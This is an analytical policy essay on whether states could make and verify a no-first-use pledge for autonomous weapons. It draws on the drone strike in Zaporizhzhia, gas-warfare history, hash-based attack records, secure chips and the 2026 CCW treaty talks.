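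In a New York Times interview relayed by razomua.media, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them "will be protected". A minister who believes this will not give up the weapons, but might still promise not to use them first.

### From Libya to Zaporizhzhia

For several years the best-known candidate for a first autonomous attack was in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops the year before, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether they had been used that way or had killed anyone. The manufacturer said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The ICRC cites the panel's report only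 to illustrate a trend towards offensive autonomous weapons. Nothing made public since seems to have settled what the drones did.

In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker claimed that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. Scharre pointed out that nobody had independently verified this, though the technology for such attacks certainly existed.

Kateryna Bondar's study for CSIS found in 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine and that people still decided whether to attack. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* also reported her view that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield yet. Ukrainian forces had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones the country built that year. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with each other, were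 still small experiments.

The word "autonomous" in Ukrainian announcements does not reliably show whether a person or a machine chose the target. According to CSIS, Ukraine has no official definition and often uses the word for anything unmanned. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated the robots remotely. In November 2026 UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* described a combat mission in which a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without a pilot. Driving without a pilot does not make the robot an autonomous weapon.

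Similar care is needed with Ukraine's drone strikes deep inside Russia in June 2025. Nehal Bhuta, the international lawyer Fleming interviewed, says these drones used machine learning to select and strike targets "on the basis of preprogrammed instructions". If the instructions identified particular aircraft on a particular airfield, people had already made most of the choice. By January 2026, according to Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), more of the drones at the front could complete the final stage of an attack without a person, though a pilot could still have picked the target.

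The best-documented case of software choosing a target happened on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times. The Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but had no antennas to communicate with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted. Experts could therefore see the terrain images it used to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of target it was meant to recognise and attack.

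Operators had apparently sent the drone to that gas station, and its software was supposed to pick the final target on arrival. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the software could recognise propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who had a motive to accuse Russia. Outsiders confirmed part of it. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. But the newspaper's article does not show the wreck of the fatal drone, and only the Ukrainian account describes the contents of the code, which matter most. Bondar, who had been sceptical a year earlier, called the attack the first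 documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

None of the usual limits on ship and tank defences applied in Zaporizhzhia. The drone was flying over a city, nobody could abort its attack, and a propane tank is a civilian object unless its military use makes it a target. The ICRC doubts that software can determine whether an object has become a target from a general description of what targets look like.

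Ukraine has been testing a similar weapon. Fedorov said in a New York Times interview, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot had flown test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. No outsider seems to have examined these drones, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths. Still, a former minister's statement about his own side's weapons is more credible than an accusation against the enemy. Ukraine says Russia began its tests in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. Without dates for the tests in Crimea, each government could claim that the other went first.

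Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, but that does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Kryzhanivska also reports that analysts warn Russia is using its recent daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems. If they are right, an army can prepare to use autonomous targeting without yet breaking a pledge against it.

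Interceptors that target other drones are less controversial. In December 2026 Ukraine said that an AI-guided interceptor had brought down a jet-powered Russian Geran-5 by meeting it head-on rather than from behind (Laichter (2026), in *AI-guided drone takes down Geran-5 head-on, Ukraine says*). The phrase "AI-guided" leaves open whether a person picked the target. That question matters less here than in Zaporizhzhia because nobody was aboard the Geran. A pledge could exempt interceptors along with ship defences.

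The evidence from the Middle East and Sudan is much weaker. GIGA asserts that armed forces have used autonomous weapons heavily in Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan, but it describes no incident in which a weapon picked its own target. Much of the argument about Gaza concerns software that recommends targets to people, which falls outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons.

### What a victim could find out

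Suppose a drone destroys an army truck near the front. The army has the wreck of the drone, a video of the attack and recordings of radio signals in the area, and it wants to know whether a person chose the truck as the target.

| Evidence | What investigators could learn | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck with no antenna and no optical fibre | Nobody could steer the drone or cancel the attack after launch | Whether somebody chose the truck before launch |
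| Wreck with an antenna | The drone could have had a link to a pilot | Whether the link worked and what the pilot did |
| Onboard computer, if readable | What objects the software could recognise, and perhaps a log of the flight | Possibly everything, if the log is missing |
| Video | Whether the truck was moving and how the drone approached | Whether a pilot or software was steering |
| Radio signal until impact | A pilot could probably see the target | Whether the pilot chose it or merely watched |
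| Radio signal that stops before impact | The drone probably flew the last stretch alone | Whether the pilot had already marked the truck |

The victim would have a strong case if the truck was moving, the drone had neither an antenna nor a fibre-optic cable, and the computer was readable. Nobody could have entered the coordinates of a moving truck in advance, so the software must have picked it out, unless somebody had pointed the drone at it before launch. If the truck had been parked since the day before, the missing antenna would prove little, because a person could have entered its position.

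In a more typical case, the drone has an antenna and its video signal cuts out 400 metres from the truck. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in about 14 seconds. The pilot could have marked the truck from a kilometre away, before the signal failed, or the software could have found it afterwards. The wreck, the video and the recordings might look the same either way.

A lost signal could be a misleading sign that software chose the target. Suppose that in 100 strikes a pilot chose the target 95 times and software chose it five times, and that the signal fails early in 60 percent of the pilots' strikes and in all of the software's. The victim would record 62 strikes with a lost signal, but software would have chosen the target in only five of them, or 8 percent. A government that treated every lost signal as a violation would be wrong about the other 57.

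An army could set its drones to obey a pilot while the link works and to look for targets themselves when it fails. Such drones would comply with a no-first-use pledge until the victim's own jammer cut the link and caused the violation. The attacker could then say that it had never intended to use the autonomous mode.

The use of gas is easier to recognise than the use of an autonomous weapon because gas injures people differently from explosives and leaves residues that laboratories can identify, as the OPCW did in Ukraine. It is often harder to establish who released the gas. At Bari, for example, it belonged to the victims' own side. A drone's wreck and flight path will often point to the army that launched it, but the explosion is the same whether a person or software chose the target. The best evidence of that choice is in the attacker's computers and launch records, which the victim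 cannot see unless the attacker agrees to some technical means of proving human control.

The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that several drones failed to explode and that Russia had not encrypted the computer. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia from copying it, and Russia could easily do the same. Even though the code was readable, the newspaper's account appeared seven weeks after the attack. A government under pressure to retaliate might already have acted by then.

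### Whether first use has already happened

Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, treats the Zaporizhzhia strike as a first because a drone with no connection to its operator "determined targets on its own". Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also calls the drone fully autonomous. According to GIGA, autonomous weapons are already in heavy use in several wars.

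One objection is that a person did choose the target, since operators sent the drone to a particular gas station. On this view, the software only decided which part of the station to hit, like a missile homing in on a target that a person has already chosen. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such missiles.

The argument for calling the strike autonomous seems stronger if the Ukrainian account of the code is right. The software was looking for anything that matched its description of a propane tank, and might have attacked one that the operators did not know was there. But the disagreement is partly about the size of the search area. Operators who send a drone to one gas station have made most of the choice of target, but they have made very little of it if they send the drone to look for tanks across a whole city. A pledge would have to set how large an area software may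 search before the choice counts as the software's.

A more sceptical press report held by the AI Incident Database says, correctly, that nothing close to the robot in the film *The Terminator* exists in Ukraine, but a pledge on autonomous targeting would apply to much simpler machines, such as a cheap drone that can recognise a tank. In the same report, Peter Asaro, vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, puts the moral line at "the capacity to autonomously select targets", which some weapons crossed long ago.

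| Where a pledge might draw the line | Has anyone crossed it? |
|---|---|
| Any weapon that selects targets after activation | Yes, long ago, with mines and homing torpedoes |
| Software picks a target in a populated area and nobody can intervene | Probably, in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 |
| Software picks out people as targets | No well-documented case, apart from mines |

A pledge against software that selects people as targets could still take effect before such attacks become common. If the drone's software was searching for propane tanks, the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia were not its intended targets. Scharre supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because software would struggle to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a real surrender from a fake one. A rule against such weapons would also be nearly as simple as "no gas".

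Scharre also argues that the harm from such weapons would far exceed their military value. This is less certain than it was in 2024. Drones now make it dangerous to move on foot or by vehicle across a wide zone on both sides of the front in Ukraine. An army whose pilots there keep losing the link to their drones would gain a good deal from drones that could find soldiers without one.

A breach of the rule would also be hard to prove. If a drone killed a soldier on a motorcycle, the attacker could say that its software was set to detect motorcycles. Pilots already hunt individual soldiers with drones, so another death of this kind would not stand out. Russia and Ukraine could both adopt the rule without first settling who had broken it, but they could hardly do so with a rule that covered the drones over Zaporizhzhia and Crimea.

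## Checking compliance, for gas and for autonomous weapons

The Geneva Protocol provided no inspectors, so a government that suspected a gas attack had to rely on its own doctors, chemists and spies. Scharre and Lamberth argue that agreements without formal verification can still work if each side has some way of observing whether the other complies. They list several such agreements, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets.

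The evidence governments need depends on what they have promised. To check a promise not to use gas first, they need evidence that gas was used and of who used it. A ban on possession also requires checks on factories and depots. Investigators have sometimes confirmed the use of gas within weeks, but identifying the user has taken months or years, and checking stocks requires a large permanent organisation.

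### Investigating gas attacks

Iran first told the United Nations on 3 November 1983 that Iraq was using chemical weapons, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984). SIPRI notes that Iran reported at least 14 further attacks in one 31-day period, with more than 2,200 people wounded.

The UN specialists conclusively verified one attack, at Hoor-ul-Huzwaizeh on 13 March 1984, and their evidence supported Iran's claims about at least six others. The UN issued their report on 26 March. The next day, Iran alleged another attack, on 17 March, in another letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 March 1984* (1984). The Security Council took up the report on 30 March, according to the agenda of its *2524th Meeting* (1984).

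The report came only 13 days after the attack it verified, but 144 days after Iran's first allegation. Most of that delay occurred before the specialists started work.

UN investigators took two more years to name Iraq. *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* describes how Manuel Dominguez, a doctor appointed by the Secretary-General, examined Iranian patients in European hospitals in 1985 and found that mustard gas had injured them. Most of the patients said that aircraft had dropped it, but their injuries could not show whose gas it was. The next mission spent six days in Iran in early 1986, examining attack sites and pieces of weapons as well as casualties. According to *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*, its members unanimously blamed Iraqi forces and warned that the attacks had become more intense.

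Governments can decide to retaliate much faster than this. Churchill called for a raid on Berlin the day after German bombs fell on London in August 1940. In Morrow's data, one side's first violation usually led to a violation by the other within five days. Even the 13-day investigation of 1984 would have been too slow to inform such decisions.

In 1987 the UN General Assembly created the Secretary-General's Mechanism, a regular procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. Zanders notes that the Geneva Protocol supplied its legal foundation, so the treaty gained a means of investigation 62 years after its signing. According to *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), any member state can report an alleged attack, and the Secretary-General can then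 send a team without waiting for a vote. But the UN has to assemble a team each time because the mechanism is not a standing body. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists investigations in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013.

The Syrian case shows how much verification depends on access. The Secretary-General set up a mission on 21 March 2013, two days after an alleged attack at Khan al-Assal, but its inspectors reached Damascus only in August, once the Syrian government had agreed. They were still there on 21 August, when a large sarin attack hit a Damascus suburb. Their report on that attack, published 26 days later, confirmed the use of sarin, but the mission had no mandate to name the attacker.

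According to Al-Bab's document collection *Syria and chemical weapons*, the Security Council asked in August 2015 for a joint UN-OPCW body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible". After the sarin attack of April 2017, American missiles hit a Syrian air base within three days. The joint body named the Syrian government as responsible in October, more than six months after the attack. The following month Russia, Syria's ally, blocked the renewal of the body's mandate. UNODA later collected lessons for any similar body in future, and the OPCW formed its own team to identify attackers in Syria.

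### Checking what a state holds

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified that most of them were destroyed, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper uses the convention as a model for controls on AI.

Undeclared sites are harder to check. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of hiding something can demand a "challenge inspection", but no member has ever done so (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Governments may have feared that an inspection would expose their intelligence sources, or embarrass them by finding nothing.

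In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the founders of the League of Nations, suggested relying on openness instead. According to Zanders, Cecil wanted scientists to publish all their research on war gases, because a gas that everyone understood would be of little use to an attacker. The League's Assembly unanimously agreed to have a commission consider the idea. But the Assembly could not make anyone publish, and Germany later kept its nerve agents secret from the Allies until 1945.

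### Why the difference lies in software

Inspectors can tell a civilian nuclear programme from a military one partly by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with an AI data centre, where permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical trace that distinguishes them. Attack drones present the same difficulty, because the same drone can wait for a pilot's order or choose its own target, depending on its software.

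Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that turning a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They expected that serious programmes would at least need large-scale testing, which would be hard to hide. That was reasonable in 2013, but Russia and Ukraine have since tested autonomous drones during their war, where one more drone attracts little notice.

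Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to refuse. Altmann adds that even a clean result would mean little, because the owner could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A state could keep the forbidden version on a memory card and install it on thousands of drones in a few days, whereas cheating on a missile treaty requires building missiles, which takes time and leaves something for inspectors to find.

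Limits on visible features avoid this problem. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because a missile is easier to see than what is inside it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could likewise ban all small armed drones. Altmann agrees that a ban on every armed uncrewed vehicle would be the easiest rule to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts, but thinks it is too late to adopt one. About 40 countries have armed drones, and neither Russia nor Ukraine would give up its most widely used weapon to make a treaty easier to verify.

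States could also regulate behaviour that others can see. Scharre and Lamberth give the examples of rules on how close uncrewed ships may come to other vessels and what signals they must give before using force. Such rules could prevent accidents in peacetime. They would do little to help check compliance with a pledge on targeting, because an attack looks much the same whether a pilot or software chose the target.

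Scharre and Lamberth also consider controlling chips, which would work only if the forbidden capability needed scarce chips. The minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each, so chip controls look like a poor way to restrict small weapons.

### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. A person would have to order each attack by an uncrewed weapon, and the attacking state would keep evidence of the order in a form it could not alter.

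The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A state can therefore hand over the hash immediately and keep the file secret for as long as it needs to. The steps below combine the 2013 proposal with Altmann's later version.

1. The operator and the responsible commander unlock the control station with personal electronic keys.
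2. The station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, from just before the choice of target until just after the order to attack. The state keeps this recording.
3. A device with a published design, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box", calculates the recording's hash and stores it with the time of the order.
4. The station sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired. The order has to come before the shot, and the arrival of the hash shows that the weapon was in contact with that station.
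5. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure connection.
6. Months later, it picks some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks for the recordings. It calculates each hash again and compares the result with the one it already holds.

Random checks are much better at catching repeated violations than a single one. If the organisation checked one attack in 100 at random, it would have a 1 percent chance of selecting a single forbidden attack, a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of 100, and a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one of 300. These figures assume that every forbidden attack leaves a trace in the glass boxes and that inspectors recognise it.

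Matching hashes prove only that a recording has not changed since the attack, so a recording that was misleading from the start would still pass. An army could let software choose the target and have a soldier press the button a second before the drone strikes, and the recording would show a real person giving a real order. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands cannot show whether that person thought about the decision. The German naval staff planned a similar deception in 1939. Submarine captains would log deliberate sinkings as mistakes from the start, so nobody would have to alter the logs later.

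Large-scale forgery might still be detectable. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. An army could also feed fake video to its control stations, and such video has become easier to make since 2013. But the army would have to make it before sealing the record, without knowing what witnesses or the enemy's cameras had seen.

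The scheme suits large drones that fire missiles and return to base better than the small drones that carry out most attacks in Ukraine, because the small ones destroy themselves and their glass boxes. For these, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station before impact and that the station calculate and store both hashes. The attacker would then hold all the evidence. Jamming could also leave an incomplete record for a pilot who obeyed the rule by marking the target before losing the link. The organisation would accuse many innocent pilots if it counted every incomplete record as a violation, but excusing every such record would let an army blame jamming for whatever it wanted to hide.

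Gubrud and Altmann want states to register every remotely operated weapon, so a wreck with no trace of a glass box would also be suspicious. Checking every drone might be manageable. Ukraine built nearly 2 million in 2024, and at ten minutes each, inspecting them would occupy about 170 full-time inspectors for a year. Ukraine would probably worry more about foreigners learning where its factories are, since Russia wants to bomb them.

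The organisation's database would hold the time of each attack as well as the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole it would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. An enemy could use the times to count a unit's attacks and see when it was busiest, which is another reason to delay the transfer or combine data from many units.

The scheme checks attacks, so a software update after an inspection matters less than it would if inspectors were certifying the drone's software. The remaining danger is an update that lets the drone attack without alerting its glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would have the box detect shots independently, and inspectors would periodically check that it still worked.

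Delay is a more serious problem for a conditional commitment. Altmann expects the organisation to wait months for the recordings, though probably not much more than a year, so that they no longer help the enemy. A government deciding whether to retaliate cannot wait that long. But an accused state could choose to release a recording within hours, and the hash would show that it had not made up the evidence after the accusation. The scheme might therefore do more to prevent false alarms than to catch violators. At Anzio, the American commander could reportedly give the Germans only his word that the gas was an accident.

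### Hardware that reports its own software

Another approach is to build the check into the computer. In remote attestation, a secure chip calculates the hash of the software a device is running and signs it with a secret key. A remote inspector can then compare the hash with those of approved versions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines this with "rollback protection", which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. If the combination worked, it would largely solve the problem of updates, because a new version would produce a new hash.

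Somebody would still have to decide which versions to approve. Software that recognises tanks and asks a pilot for permission to attack may differ by a few lines from software that attacks without asking, so the reviewers would need to read the code closely. The owner could also remove the secure chip and install an ordinary one.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider secure chips for military drones and call the idea "quite speculative". They leave open how to turn an arms control rule into something a chip can check, how to stop a state from swapping the chips when war begins, and how rivals could confirm that the chips were installed without learning too much about the weapon. A chip may not even be able to detect that it is controlling a drone.

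Aarne and Petrie distinguish chips that only report what they are doing from chips that block rule violations. A state can switch off the reports at any time, but Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still hold if both sides want verification and each can respond in kind when the other stops. This is close to the logic of the 1925 reservations. A chip that blocks violations would give a stronger guarantee, but if nobody could unlock it, its owner could not retaliate in kind, and the commitment would work more like a ban on possession.

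*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes a built-in hardware stop that would disable an autonomous weapon when an authority revoked its legal permission. An army would have to be very sure that the enemy could never trigger the stop.

### When inspection reveals too much

States seldom let inspectors go anywhere and see everything, though doing so could solve many of these problems. The reason, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), is that an inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival can use the information to defeat it. Suppose that deterring cheating takes a 60 percent chance of detection, but any access giving more than a 40 percent chance would also show the rival how to win a war. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides, even if both would be better off with an agreement.

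The main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It mostly obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that both protected him and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which helped lead to the 2003 invasion.

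The same trade-off helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships in the shipyards. Checking the other forces would have required inspections, which Britain feared would reveal how few military supplies it had. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, though the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending.

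Their model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state that began building weapons would be caught at once and end up no better off than without an agreement. This reasoning applies better to building weapons than to using them first, since first use can do its damage before the victim responds.

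The Geneva Protocol largely avoided the trade-off because it banned only use, and armies could often recognise a gas attack without entering enemy territory. A pledge on autonomous targeting would also ban only use, but the evidence would be in the attacker's computers. Checking compliance would therefore require access that states have usually resisted giving even in peacetime.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of controlling it. According to the summary in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily distinguish military from civilian uses and when the technology is used across much of a country's economy and armed forces. Drone software meets both conditions, since the same image recognition can find a tank, a tractor or a lost hiker.

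Defenders of verification reply that a well-designed check can establish one fact and reveal little else. The United States and the Soviet Union achieved this in the 1980s when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, but American officials later realised that they could not accept this themselves. The final treaty let inspectors monitor a missile factory with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside.

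Sealed records and secure chips are meant to do the same for software, but a chip's report is only as trustworthy as the chip, whereas a warhead gives off neutrons whatever its owner wants. Fujimoto and Benz write that international checks on AI weapons would need a computer system that every participating country trusts, and that nobody has built one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a chip for the device, which would lock if the chips' results didn't match. Each side would then need to trust only its own chip, though both would also have to trust the casing that protects the chips.

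A neutral organisation could also see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept this in principle, but the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gives governments a strong reason to doubt it.

### What exists in late 2026

| Method | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | Routine recordings of remote attacks, and standard hash software | A tested glass box, and rules for drones that destroy themselves |
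| Secure chips that report their software | Commercial security chips and open-source designs | A design that rivals trust, and a version for weapons |
| Chips that run only approved tasks | Designs for data centres, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put two to five years away in 2025 | Mass production of new hardware |
| Hardware stop inside a weapon | A written proposal | A working device |

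Most of the research concerns data centres, which stay in one place, so inspectors can find the chips and return to them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling large-scale AI development. Seven of them use on-site inspectors, and only four use checks built into chips. Autonomous weapons would be harder to check this way, because nobody can station an inspector beside every drone at the front.

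Altmann thinks the recording scheme would cost little and that the main obstacle is political will. That seems too optimistic for small drones, since Altmann's list of unfinished work includes the rules for weapons that destroy themselves and a systematic study of cheating. But politics has also been an obstacle. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) objected that the draft text under discussion at the UN no longer asked states to ensure that the effects of such weapons were "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them.

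Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had no other way to detect cheating and undetected cheating could be catastrophic for them. Rivals with autonomous weapons also have no other way to detect cheating, but they may not yet believe that it could be catastrophic.

Altmann suggests that armies could begin before there is a treaty, by voluntarily sealing records of their attacks and leaving the hashes with an intermediary both sides trust. The first army to do so would give up very little and would have evidence ready if an enemy accused it of letting a machine choose the target.

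## What states have offered on autonomous weapons

No government appears to have promised, as Britain did with gas, not to use autonomous weapons unless its enemies used them first. Diplomats have instead spent more than ten years debating whether these weapons need new law. Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

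### The conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a milder resolution that, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), asked the CCW's members to finish a set of draft elements "with a view to future negotiation".

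The CCW's members had two proposed timetables for a treaty before they met in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). Further Russian objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. The talks were due to end on 20 November but ran until after 4 a.m. the next day, with negotiators spending hours on a few words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026),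 a Reuters report.

The conference gave the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide only at the end whether the result is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This outcome keeps Schialer's two years but drops the commitment to a protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account, which describes the talks as a collapse. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. A treaty is still possible, but every state that opposed one in November can oppose it again in 2028.

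The United States and Russia both opposed a treaty mandate. Their reasons are clearer in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. He thought that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The American delegate wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, and suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their legal obligations. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference itself.

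The larger European powers took a softer line than the seven states. In September France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever could command consensus. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding. Britain asked for a mandate with broad support. Switzerland still wanted a treaty but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. Of these positions, Switzerland's would most easily accommodate a no-first-use pledge.

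The counts of supporters measure different things:

| Count | Who counted | What the states supported |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | UN vote, October 2026 | Negotiations on "an instrument", binding or not |
| 130 | Stop Killer Robots, worldwide | A legally binding instrument |
| 98 | Stop Killer Robots, halfway through the conference | A legally binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

The figure of 130 comes from *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), and the figure of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots). The second figure is lower at least partly because the CCW has fewer members than the United Nations. Reuters put the number at around 100.

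All these figures show a large majority, but they are little help in predicting whether a promise would restrain a war. That depends mainly on the states likely to use the weapons. Three of the five states that voted no in October (the United States, Russia and Israel) are major arms producers, though China did not vote no.

### What the experts agreed in September

The new talks will build on a non-binding text that the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that humanitarian law applies, and sets out prohibitions and regulations. It also requires "control and human judgement", and lists measures to reduce risk and to keep people accountable.

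An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Under this wording, the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would be autonomous if its software was meant to pick out the tank, even though its operators apparently chose the gas station.

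The draft then takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which bans some systems and regulates the rest. It bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For all other systems, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also make sure the weapon can be switched off or disables itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement.

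Most of the bans restate existing law, which forbids armies to use inherently indiscriminate weapons, whether or not software controls them. An army that believes its drones are lawful would not have to give any up. The regulations could change more, since a limit on area or duration would restrict a drone that searches a whole city, but the draft mostly phrases them as recommendations, using "should".

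In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the July 2026 version as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which earlier drafts had included but the July version left out, would have allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Software that had learned to treat the bus as a target might still strike it then.

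The text lost more provisions in the last week. Brazil's delegate told the September meeting that the final version no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and no longer recognised the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed rules that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's freedom to alter its own mission. Both matter a great deal if a software update can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

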